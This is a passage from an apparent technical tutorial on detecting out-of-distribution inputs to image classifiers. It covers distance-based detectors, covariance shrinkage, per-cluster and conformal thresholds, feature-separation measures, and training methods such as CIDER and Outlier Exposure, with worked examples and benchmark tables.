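They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If a class were normally distributed in about 1,000 dimensions, nearly all its feature vectors would have length close to √(tr(Σ) + ‖μ_c‖²), where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. The ViT's features roughly fitted this prediction, but the SwinV2's varied far more in length, both within and between classes. Images with long features received large distances and images with short features received small ones, whether they were ID or OOD. A plain black image often produces short features, so the detector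 could accept it as ID.

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to unit length before computing the centroids, the covariance and the distances. As *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes, the method has no settings to tune. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over five outlier sets, first for three of the networks and then for all 44:

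| Detector | SwinV2 | ViT | ResNet-50 | All 44 networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 43.4% | 46.5% | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| KNN | 40.0% | 54.3% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 41.6% | 25.7% | 49.5% | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 36.9% | 30.8% | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 26.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 30.6% | 31.5% | 70.4% | 38.9% |

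Scaling improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks. The ViT and the ResNet-50 in the table are two of the three exceptions. Scaling also helped with 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise. For the SwinV2, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten of these sets, while the scaled version stayed below 10% on all of them.

These results reverse the ranking that Sun and colleagues found on ImageNet, where KNN did far better than the Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues found KNN ahead on all four of their test sets even with vision transformers, while the Mahalanobis distance led by almost 29 points on Müller and Hein's ViT. The networks and test sets differed, so the two studies don't show which distance is better in general. Both take little compute, and a developer can compare them on their own network.

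### Clipping extreme training features

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the stored training features instead of the distance. Some training images have extreme values in one or more features, which can be closer to near-OOD inputs than to most ID inputs. The method limits each stored feature to a range around its mean that contains a chosen percentage of the training images. If the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5, a stored value of 4 becomes 1.5. The method does not change the features of new inputs.

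On ImageNet, clipping lowered the FPR95 of KNN by 5.7 percentage points on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs. It also lowered the average FPR95 over five outlier sets from 27.9% to 25.3% for NNGuide, which combines neighbour distances with the classifier's confidence. It helped the SSD detector much less. The paper counts iNaturalist as near-OOD, but OpenOOD's current near-OOD test for ImageNet uses NINCO and SSB-hard, so the gain on the hardest outliers remains uncertain.

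### Too few clusters, and wrong ones

The number of clusters can change which inputs look normal. If k-means merged the dogs and cats of the worked example into one cluster, its centroid would lie at (3, 0), the midpoint that the detector flagged before. An input there would then have a distance of zero and look more normal than any real dog or cat.

This does not always happen in practice. Sehwag and colleagues obtained good results from a single cluster, as did Barkley and colleagues with large general backbones. With hundreds of features, an unfamiliar image may be more likely to differ from the ID data in a direction where those data hardly vary than to fall exactly between two classes.

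With too many clusters, each one contains fewer images, so its mean and covariance are less reliable. A few mislabelled or damaged images may also form their own cluster, and the detector would then accept similar images as normal.

Clustering errors can also widen a cluster. If one in ten images in the dog cluster is really a cat, the centroid moves from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0), and the variance along the first axis rises from 1 to 4.24. If each cluster has its own covariance, the midpoint's squared distance to the dogs falls from 9 to 1.4, so the detector accepts it.

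In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) avoided the Mahalanobis distance for this reason. They grouped unlabelled images with a method that encourages neighbouring images to share a cluster, then fine-tuned a pretrained network to predict those clusters. They scored each input by its distance to the nearest training images. This score doesn't use the cluster assignments, but errors in them can still affect the features the network learns.

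### Small samples and unstable covariance

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance along each direction, so it is most sensitive to errors in the smallest variances. Suppose a small sample of dogs has a variance of 0.01 along the second axis, when the true variance is 0.25. The point (0, 0.5) is one standard deviation from the true centre, with a squared distance of 1, but the detector would calculate 0.5² / 0.01 = 25 and flag it.

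The Mahalanobis distance cannot be computed from too few images. The features of n images vary in at most n − 1 directions, and the formula would divide by zero in the rest. An ImageNet class has fewer images than a ResNet-50 has features (2,048), so the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse. A shared covariance matrix avoids this problem by pooling more than a million images, but it assumes that all classes spread in the same way.

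A standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a round shape:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − a) Σ + a v I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and a is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the estimated variances are 1 and 0.01, so v = 0.505. With a = 0.1, the smaller variance becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.505 = 0.0595. The squared distance of (0, 0.5) drops from 25 to 4.2, so the detector accepts the point. Chen and colleagues use a similar correction that adds a multiple of the identity matrix.

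Sehwag and colleagues used shrinkage to estimate the covariance of outliers from just five examples of each outlier class. They then scored each input by subtracting its distance to these outliers from its distance to the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the AUROC rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. This gain depends on having examples of the outliers, and it doesn't measure how much shrinkage would help with ID clusters, which usually contain many more images.

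Shrinkage also makes the detector less sensitive to real shifts along directions in which the ID features vary little. The shifted input above the pancake of ID features had a squared distance of 100 because the variance in that direction was only 0.01. Adding 0.1 to every variance would reduce the squared distance to about 9.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance dynamically. On OpenOOD's near-OOD tests with ResNet-18, this lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 73.3% to 62.5% and raised the AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8%. Gains this large suggest that the usual covariance estimate is a major reason for poor near-OOD detection.

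### One threshold or one per cluster

To set the usual 95% threshold, Sehwag and colleagues held back a separate calibration set of ID images. A threshold set on training images would be too strict, because training has pulled their features closer to the centroids than the features of new images are. With KNN, each training image would also be its own nearest neighbour.

Using a single threshold for all clusters can produce different false-alarm rates for each. Suppose cat images vary more than dog images and the developer holds back 1,000 of each. A threshold that flags 5% of the 2,000 images might flag 90 cats and 10 dogs. The false-alarm rate would then be 9% for cats and 1% for dogs.

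Müller and Hein found signs of this on ImageNet. When they set one threshold to accept 95% of the ID test images for the SwinV2, the wrongly flagged images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. Each class had 50 test images, so if every image had been equally likely to be flagged, about 920 classes would have had at least one wrongly flagged image. Scaling the features to unit length raised the number to 728, so the risk became more even but still differed between classes.

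A separate threshold for each cluster can equalise false-alarm rates across clusters. The developer groups the held-back images by their nearest cluster, then sets each cluster's threshold at the distance that accepts 95% of its group. The developer does not group them by true class because the detector must score new inputs without class labels.

Separate thresholds have two drawbacks. The looser threshold for cats accepts more foxes whose features are close to those of cats. Each threshold also depends on fewer images. With 50 held-back images per cluster, only two or three lie above the threshold, so one unusual photograph can move it noticeably. A developer with little data may do better with one threshold for each group of similar classes.

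### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns held-back distances into a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, even if the features are not normally distributed. It compares a new input's distance with the distances of n held-back ID images:

p = (1 + number of held-back images at least as far away) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate α. For example, suppose the developer has 99 held-back images and sets α to 5%. If three of them are at least as far away as the new input, p = 4/100 = 4%, and the detector flags it. If seven are, p = 8%, and the detector accepts it.

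The guarantee holds because, if the new input comes from the same source as the 99 held-back images, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. Ties can only lower this chance. The argument works for any distance score as long as the developer fixes the score before looking at the held-back images.

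The 5% is an average over possible sets of held-back images. The actual rate for a single threshold typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points with 99 images and 0.7 points with 999. With n held-back images, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with fewer than 19 can never flag anything at the 5% level. If each cluster has its own threshold, each cluster needs at least 19 held-back images.

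The guarantee no longer holds if the ID images change, for instance because a new camera makes them slightly noisier. It also doesn't cover how many OOD inputs the detector will catch, since a detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would have the same false-alarm rate.

### Why most alarms can be false

A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are correct. Suppose that a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are shifted. Its detector catches 80% of the shifted inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

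| | Shifted | Normal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Accepted | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms (about 14%) are correct, so a person who checks every alarm may start to ignore them.

In general, if a share b of the inputs is shifted and the detector flags a share d of the shifted inputs and a share f of the normal ones, the share of correct alarms is

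b d / (b d + (1 − b) f)

To make half the alarms correct in the example, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% while still catching 80% of the shifted inputs. A stricter threshold usually misses more shifted inputs, so meeting both targets normally requires a better score.

AUROC does not reveal the problem, because it compares one ID input with one OOD input at a time. Chen and colleagues consider it an advantage that AUROC does not depend on the ratio of ID to OOD data, since the two groups in a test often differ in size. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but to predict what share of alarms will be correct, the developer also needs an estimate of how common shifted inputs are. If a camera fault affected half of all inputs, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

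## Measuring how well features separate

Either the features or the distance score can cause a low AUROC. Measuring the features directly can help identify which is responsible, but researchers use "separation" for two quantities. Class separation is how far the known classes lie from one another. ID–OOD separation is how far shifted inputs lie from all the known classes.

Known classes can be well separated from each other but poorly separated from out-of-distribution inputs, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the known classes are dogs and cats, and foxes are out-of-distribution. If dogs and cats form narrow clusters far apart but foxes land among the dogs, a distance-based detector misses the foxes despite excellent class separation. If dogs and cats share one cluster and foxes lie far outside it, the detector catches every fox even though class separation is poor.

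### Class separation in a small example

Suppose that a network has a single feature, which places three dogs at 0, 1 and 2 and three cats at 6, 7 and 8. The silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, compares two averages for each image i:

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

Here a_i is the average distance from image i to the other images in its cluster, and b_i is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. For the dog at 1, a = 1 and b = 6, so s = 5/6, or 0.83. For the dog at 2, a = 1.5 and b = 5, so s = 0.70. The average over all six images is 0.77. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means an image is closer to another cluster than to its own.

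*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, uses the silhouette alongside two simpler measures. The Fisher ratio is the squared distance between two classes' centroids divided by the sum of the classes' variances. Class overlap is the share of images that lie closer to the wrong centroid than to their own.

Global separation gives one figure for a whole cluster c:

GS_c = (B − A) / max(A, B)

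A comes from the distances between pairs of images within the cluster, and B from the distances to images in the closest other cluster. Both use only the smallest x% of the distances, so with a small x, they mainly reflect the images nearest the border between clusters.

Cluster purity is the share of images in a cluster, found by an algorithm such as k-means, that belong to the cluster's most common class. A cluster of 500 images with 490 dogs has a purity of 98%. Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters and reaches 100% if every image has its own cluster, so it is only useful for comparing clusterings with similar numbers of clusters.

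The table shows how these measures change when the dog at 2 moves to 5, next to the cats. It gives global separation for the dogs, using the average of all the distances, and purity for the less pure of two k-means clusters.

| Measure | Dogs at 0, 1 and 2 | Dogs at 0, 1 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average silhouette | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Fisher ratio | 27 | 4.7 |
| Class overlap | 0% | 17% |
| Global separation | 0.78 | 0.33 |
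| Cluster purity | 100% | 75% |

Newer work often measures angles instead. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) represents each class by one or more prototypes, which are typical points in the feature space. It scores each prototype as the sum of its average cosine similarity to its own images and its cosine distance to the nearest prototype of another class.

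None of these figures depends on the foxes. A fox at 1 would sit on the dog centroid, and the silhouette of the dogs and cats would still be 0.77. Treating the foxes as a third cluster does not solve the problem, because scattering shifted inputs lowers their silhouette even when they are easy to detect. Suppose one fox lies at −20 and another at 30. Both are at least 20 units from every dog and cat, so any reasonable detector would flag them. But the foxes are 50 units from each other, which gives the one at −20 a silhouette of (21 − 50) / 50 = −0.58.

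### The Fraunhofer study

Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, examined both quantities in the same networks. The study came from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, and two universities in Munich. The team trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three methods:

- Cross-entropy, the usual way to train a classifier, raises the probability of the correct class.
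- Supervised contrastive training (SupCon) pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away.
- SimCLR, the label-free training that Sehwag and colleagues used, pushes different images apart even if both show dogs.

On CIFAR-10, the global separation of the classes was negative before training. It rose steadily with cross-entropy and faster with SupCon, which ended with the best-separated classes. With SimCLR, it rose early and then hardly improved. Frogs, automobiles and trucks separated well, while cats and dogs remained among the worst-separated classes under every method.

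The SimCLR features might still have formed clusters that did not follow the class labels, so the team also ran k-means. For SupCon, ten k-means clusters were slightly better separated than the classes and mostly matched them, with a purity of around 90%. The SimCLR clusters largely overlapped.

The clusters also differed in size. The team measured each SupCon cluster's radius as the cosine distance from its centre within which 95% of its training images fall. The largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest, whether the clusters came from labels or from k-means. This seems to be a reason to use a separate threshold for each cluster.

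To test this, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues built many detectors, varying the clusters, the distance measure and the ranking method. They formed clusters from the class labels, from k-means or from a Gaussian mixture, or treated all the data as one cluster. They measured cosine or Mahalanobis distance, and ranked each new distance among those in its own cluster or among those in all clusters. The two rankings can disagree because a cosine distance of 0.3, for example, might exceed 99% of the distances in a narrow cluster but only 60% of those in a wide one.

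The global ranking usually gave a slightly higher AUROC. The team attributes this to the clusters overlapping enough for a single threshold to work. Another possible reason is that wide clusters have looser thresholds, which let in more unfamiliar images.

The other results varied with the setting:

- SimCLR features worked best as a single cluster with the Mahalanobis distance in almost every case. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, this combination did better than the networks trained with labels.
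- With the datasets swapped, cross-entropy with class clusters and cosine similarity came first, ahead of both contrastive methods.
- For clusters based on labels, cosine similarity always beat the Mahalanobis distance.
- On the smaller ResNet-18, AUROCs were much lower overall, and SimCLR beat the methods that use labels.

The team concluded that there was "no clear winner and not even a solid trend". SimCLR was competitive at detecting out-of-distribution inputs even though its classes overlapped. A developer therefore cannot rank networks as detectors by class separation alone.

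The clustering algorithm may matter less than these other choices. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tried six algorithms in a CIFAR-10 detector that divides its training data into clusters. Five, including k-means, gave an AUROC of 94.1%, while DBSCAN gave 89.8%. DBSCAN leaves some images without a cluster, and the detector put these into one extra group, although they could come from distant parts of the input space.

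*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), which studies a network that decodes radio signals, argues that cluster-quality scores describe how an algorithm performed, not whether its clusters are useful. The paper therefore evaluates clusters by using them for detection. Its method assigned 79.0% of in-distribution test data to a cluster, compared with 91.8% for a baseline, and the paper considers this caution desirable. But a detector that flagged everything outside the clusters would raise a false alarm on 21% of normal inputs, so the caution helps only if the detector catches many more shifted inputs than the baseline does.

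### Distances to shifted inputs

Measuring ID–OOD separation requires examples of shifted inputs. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses three averages for features z scaled to unit length, where μ_c is the typical direction of class c:

| Quantity | Average of | Taken over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compactness within classes | z · μ_y, where y is the image's own class | ID images |
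| Dispersion between classes | μ_i · μ_j | Pairs of different classes |
| ID–OOD separation | The largest z · μ_c over all classes | OOD images |

Each product is a cosine, which shrinks as the angle grows, so the result is easier to read as an angle. A fox with a cosine of 0.5 to the dog centre and 0.2 to the cat centre lies 60 degrees from its nearest class. If dogs typically lie 25 degrees from their own centre, the fox is unusually far from it.

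The average angle between out-of-distribution inputs and their nearest class can be large even when many of those inputs are hard to detect. If half of them lie 90 degrees from the nearest class and half lie 10 degrees from it, the average is 50 degrees, but the detector will probably miss the half at 10 degrees. AUROC and FPR95 reveal this problem because they are calculated from the scores of individual inputs.

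### The separation gap in DAVIS

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, measure ID–OOD separation one feature at a time. Their separation gap for the features h is the difference between two averages:

Δ_h = E[h(x_ID)] − E[h(x_OOD)]

They use it to explain why a detector should not rely on average pooling. If the earlier channel responses 0, 0, 0, 8 come from an ID image and 2, 2, 2, 2 come from an OOD image, the averages are equal, but the maxima differ by 6 and the standard deviations by about 3.5.

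DAVIS replaces the average with either the maximum, m, or the mean plus a multiple γ of the standard deviation, μ + γσ. In the example, γ = 0.5 gives a gap of about 1.7. The developer then passes the new features to an existing score such as the KNN distance, without retraining the network.

Hassan and colleagues observed that ID images have a larger standard deviation than OOD images in most channels. In those channels, adding the standard deviation must widen the gap between ID and OOD features. They also proved that wider feature gaps lead to wider gaps between the class scores, but the proof assumes that the gain is equal in every feature, which may not be true in real networks.

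A wider gap does not guarantee better detection, because detection also depends on how much the values vary. If a feature follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation s for ID and OOD images, its AUROC is Φ(Δ / (s√2)), where Δ is the gap and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A gap of 1 with s = 0.5 gives an AUROC of 92%, while a gap of 2 with s = 4 gives 64%. Multiplying a feature by ten also makes its gap ten times as wide without changing the AUROC.

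The results for ImageNet bear this out. The table gives the FPR95 of the KNN distance on two recent networks, averaged over five far-OOD and three near-OOD sets:

| Features | Swin-B, far | Swin-B, near | ConvNeXt-B, far | ConvNeXt-B, near |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 69.1% | 83.4% | 67.2% | 84.1% |
| Average plus standard deviation | 37.2% | 59.0% | 39.4% | 70.6% |
| Maximum | 66.7% | 77.8% | 80.7% | 92.1% |

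Adding the standard deviation improved detection a lot. Using the maximum made detection worse on ConvNeXt-B, although Hassan and colleagues report that, across architectures, the maximum gives a wider gap than the average does. Dividing the gap by the spread would make it a fairer guide to detection performance.

To choose γ without using real outliers, they added random noise to ID images and treated the results as OOD. This approach suits a detector that should flag any change. A developer who only wants to find new classes should check that the resulting γ does not cause false alarms on noisy images of known classes.

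### Comparing whole batches with the Fréchet distance

The separation gap compares only averages. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two sets of features, for example those of the training images and those of a new batch. When each set follows a normal distribution, its square is

‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the features are uncorrelated, this is just the sum of the squared differences in means and the squared differences in standard deviations.

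The Fréchet distance measures how far a batch has moved but not whether the move matters to the classifier. Suppose that dogs are centred at (0, 0) and cats at (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis, and that the classifier answers "cat" for any image beyond 3 on that axis. It is right 99.9% of the time. Now consider two shifts:

- Every image moves 2 units along the second axis. The Fréchet distance from the original data is 2, and accuracy stays at 99.9%.
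- The class centres move towards each other until each is 0.59 from the boundary. The overall standard deviation along the first axis falls from 3.16 to 1.16, so the Fréchet distance is again 2. Accuracy drops to 72%.

### The Dispersion Score study

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, found the same problem in real features. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Between two of the test sets, the Fréchet distance from the training data rose only from 223.36 to 224.04, while accuracy fell from 61.06% to 46.99%. The maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between datasets, also barely changed, rising from 87.63 to 88.35 between two sets with accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

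They proposed to estimate accuracy from the distances between predicted classes instead. The Dispersion Score needs neither labels nor the training data:

1. Run a batch of images through the network and group them by predicted class.
2. Compute the centroid μ_j of each group and the mean μ̄ of the whole batch.
3. With m_j images in group j and k classes, compute

   S = log( Σ_j m_j ‖μ_j − μ̄‖² / (k − 1) )

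In the example of the two shifts, moving every image sideways doesn't change this score. Moving the classes closer together reduces the distance between the predicted classes' centroids and the overall mean from 3 to about 0.93, and the score falls by 2.3.

The team also defined a compactness score, which rises as images gather more tightly around the centroids of their predicted classes:

C = −log( Σ_i ‖z_i − μ_j(i)‖² / (n − k) )

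Here n is the number of images and μ_j(i) the centroid of image i's group.

Xie and colleagues trained three networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet) on each of three datasets. For the two CIFAR datasets they used 19 types of corruption at five severities, or 95 test sets of 10,000 images each. They then measured how closely each score followed the true error. The table gives R², the share of the variation in error between test sets that a straight line explains, averaged over the three networks:

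| Score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispersion | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| Average MSP | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.727 |
| ProjNorm | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.972 |

ProjNorm retrains the network on the new batch and measures how far its weights move. It was slightly better than dispersion on two of the three datasets, but on CIFAR-10-C it took an average of 326 seconds per test set, compared with 11 seconds for dispersion.

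Compactness had little relation to the error. One likely reason is that clusters can be tight even when many predictions are wrong, since corrupted images can end up close together around the wrong centroid or near the middle of the feature space.

The Dispersion Score remained accurate with only 50 images. Using the true labels instead of the predicted ones made almost no difference on CIFAR-10-C, with an average R² of 0.970. When the batch contained only half of the classes, the average R² was still 0.942, while that of ProjNorm fell to 0.813. The weights m_j matter when a few classes dominate the batch. Without them, the R² of ResNet-50 on such batches of CIFAR-10-C fell from 0.968 to 0.748. Grouping by k-means instead of predicted class worked less well, especially with many classes, but it lets a developer score a network that has no classifier.

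The Dispersion Score had the largest prediction error of the five label-free methods compared on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool the classifier. Corruptions bring the clusters closer together, but these attacks move images into the wrong clusters and push the clusters further apart, so the score rises as accuracy falls.

### What the Dispersion Score cannot detect

The Dispersion Score describes a batch and cannot flag an individual input. If the batch contains one image, that image is both the centroid of its group and the mean of the batch, so the distance between them is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The Fréchet distance has a similar limitation because one image has no spread to compare.

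The score also assumes that the batch contains only known classes. If half the images were foxes whose features fell among those of the dogs, the predicted classes would remain far apart and the score would stay high, although the classifier would mislabel every fox.

Even for known classes, the evidence is mixed when the shift is not a synthetic corruption. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, Xie and colleagues obtained an average R² of 0.855 with dispersion. *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, reports 0.338 for the same score, dataset and three networks. On DomainNet, which is larger and also mixes styles, dispersion scored only 0.069, compared with 0.678 for the Fréchet distance. On ImageNet-C, which consists of synthetic corruptions, dispersion scored 0.939.

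The earlier study normalised the features in its PACS test, which may explain the discrepancy. Halving every feature lowers the Dispersion Score by log 4, or about 1.4, even if no prediction changes. A drawing might well produce weaker features than a photograph without being harder to classify. A developer who expects changes in style should therefore normalise the features and check the score on a few labelled batches before relying on it.

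### Tests on newer models

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways to estimate accuracy without labels on networks that included a vision transformer, ConvNeXt and two versions of CLIP. They use "dispersity" to mean how evenly the predictions spread over the classes, so it does not involve feature distances. The best measure overall was the nuclear norm, which combines dispersity with confidence. It is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, divided by √(min(n, k) · n) for n images and k classes. For two images and two classes, confident predictions of different classes give 1, confident predictions of the same class give 0.71, and 50–50 predictions for both images give 0.5.

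Averaged over four groups of tests, the nuclear norm had an R² of 0.984, compared with 0.863 for average MSP. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, MSP had an R² of only 0.543, while the nuclear norm had 0.967. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Deng and colleagues did not include the Dispersion Score, so their results support using the spread of predictions on newer models but do not show that feature dispersion also works on those models.

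*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* returned to the Fraunhofer question of which detector suits which features. It compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers and again found that no single score was always best. The authors described each network by eight measures of neural collapse, such as the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them. Similar detectors tended to work best on networks with similar values, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. Scores based on class centroids or decision boundaries did better when the classes had collapsed more tightly.

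They then used the eight measures to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new network, without using any OOD data. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and applied it to ResNet-18. Choosing the best detector from the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55 to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. Class separation can therefore help a developer decide which detectors to try first, but it does not show how well they will work. They did not test transfer to a transformer.

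Barkley and colleagues' single-cluster results with DINOv3 also support the Fraunhofer finding that self-supervised features work as one cluster. However, they add that the best method can still depend on the dataset.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the known classes form distinct clusters? | Silhouette or global separation | Labelled ID images |
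| Do clusters found without labels match the classes? | Purity | The clusters and some ID labels |
| Can the detector flag individual shifted inputs? | AUROC and FPR95 of its distance score | ID images and examples of the shift |
| Which features react to a shift? | Separation gap divided by the spread | ID images and examples of the shift |
| How far has a batch moved from the training data? | Fréchet distance | Training features and a large batch |
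| How accurate is the classifier on a shifted batch of known classes? | Nuclear norm, or dispersion for corruptions | The batch, plus other batches with known accuracy |

The Fréchet distance requires a covariance matrix, so a "large batch" here means one with more images than features, preferably many more. The accuracy estimate converts a score into a percentage using a straight line fitted to batches with known accuracy.

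The developer should measure ID–OOD separation once for sharp foxes and again for blurred dogs. If one set of "shifted" images contains both, a network that reacts strongly to blur could look better than one that recognises foxes.

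## Training a network to separate features

If in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) features overlap, a better distance score may not help much. The developer can instead train the network with an objective that moves them apart. One approach needs only ID data and pulls features from the same class together while pushing different classes apart. Another adds outliers to the training data and trains the network to favour no class on them. A third reserves directions of feature space for outliers.

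### Pulling classes together and pushing them apart

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Supervised contrastive training (SupCon) instead compares images with one another. For an image i and another image p of the same class, with features z of unit length, its loss is

−log[ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

The sum runs over all other images in the batch, and the temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity. To lower the loss, the network must make the features of dog images more similar to those of other dog images than to those of cat images.

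Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that SupCon separates the classes enough for classification but not for detection. Their method, CIDER, gives each class a prototype μ_c, a unit vector that follows a running average of the class's features. It then minimises two losses together. The compactness loss draws each image towards its own prototype:

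L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log[ exp(z_i · μ_c(i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · μ_j / τ) ]

The dispersion loss spreads the prototypes of the C classes apart:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log[ (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i · μ_j / τ) ]

With only two classes, dogs and cats, and τ = 0.1, the dispersion loss is ten times the cosine between the two prototypes. The loss is 5 when the prototypes are 60 degrees apart, 0 at 90 degrees and −10 at 180 degrees. Ming and colleagues expect a fox's features to fall between the dogs and the cats, so a wider gap leaves the fox further from both.

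They measured the resulting angles on CIFAR-10 test images. The last column shows how much further OOD images lie from their nearest prototype than ID images do, averaged over five outlier sets:

| Training | Between prototypes | From ID images to own prototype | Extra angle for OOD images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

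CIDER's clusters are barely tighter than SupCon's, but they are 12 degrees further apart. Ten classes can be at most about 96 degrees apart when all the angles between them are equal, so CIDER's clusters can't be spread much further.

Compared with SupCon on a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIDER lowered the average FPR95 from 60.2% to 46.9% with the KNN distance and from 67.2% to 44.4% with the Mahalanobis distance. The gains differed even between two collections of scenes. With KNN, FPR95 fell from 49.0% to 16.2% on LSUN but only from 80.7% to 79.6% on Places. The AUROC on Places worsened from 77.6% to 73.4%, slightly below that of MSP on an ordinary classifier.

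The dispersion loss caused some of this unevenness. Adding it to the compactness loss raised the average AUROC from 85.7% to 87.7%, but results improved only on LSUN, textures and house numbers and got worse on the other two sets. With the dispersion loss alone, the classifier's accuracy was 2%, because nothing tied the images to their prototypes.

CIDER's advantage over SupCon may also depend on the network. Wu and colleagues list an FPR95 of 52.1% for CIDER on CIFAR-100 and 45.2% for SupCon with KNN, although they took the SupCon figure from another paper.

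*CASE* (Feng, Jin and Wang, 2024) also combines a compactness loss with a separability loss, but measures Euclidean distances between unit vectors. These distances rank vectors in the same order as angles do, so the main differences from CIDER are that the class centres are parameters trained along with the network's weights, and that the network learns a scaling factor for each image.

On CIFAR-100, CASE had an average FPR95 of 47.3% over nine outlier sets, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary classifier scored with MSP. Part of that difference comes from the score. CASE uses ODIN, the method of Liang, Li and Srikant, which rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before scoring it. When the CASE network was scored with MSP instead, its FPR95 was 65.8%. The ordinary classifiers were also weak. The one for CIFAR-10 misclassified 8.3% of test images, compared with 4.9% for CASE and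 about 5% for the same type of network that Genç and colleagues trained with cross-entropy. Some of CASE's advantage may therefore reflect better training.

### Training with auxiliary outliers

Contrastive training never shows the network an outlier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add outliers to the training data and train the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when it receives one. The extra loss for an outlier x is

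L_OE(x) = −(1/C) Σ_j log f_j(x)

where f_j(x) is the probability of class j. For a cat–dog classifier, probabilities of 98% and 2% give a loss of 1.97, while 50% and 50% give the minimum of 0.69. The full objective adds this loss, multiplied by a constant, to the ordinary cross-entropy on ID images. Hendrycks and colleagues set the constant to 0.5 for images and fine-tuned most of their image classifiers for only ten epochs, or passes through the training data.

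For the CIFAR classifiers, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For the two larger datasets, they came from the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes, without the usual 1,000. The table gives the average FPR95 of the MSP score, with OOD as the positive class:

| ID data | Before | After Outlier Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
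| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places | 63.5% | 28.2% |

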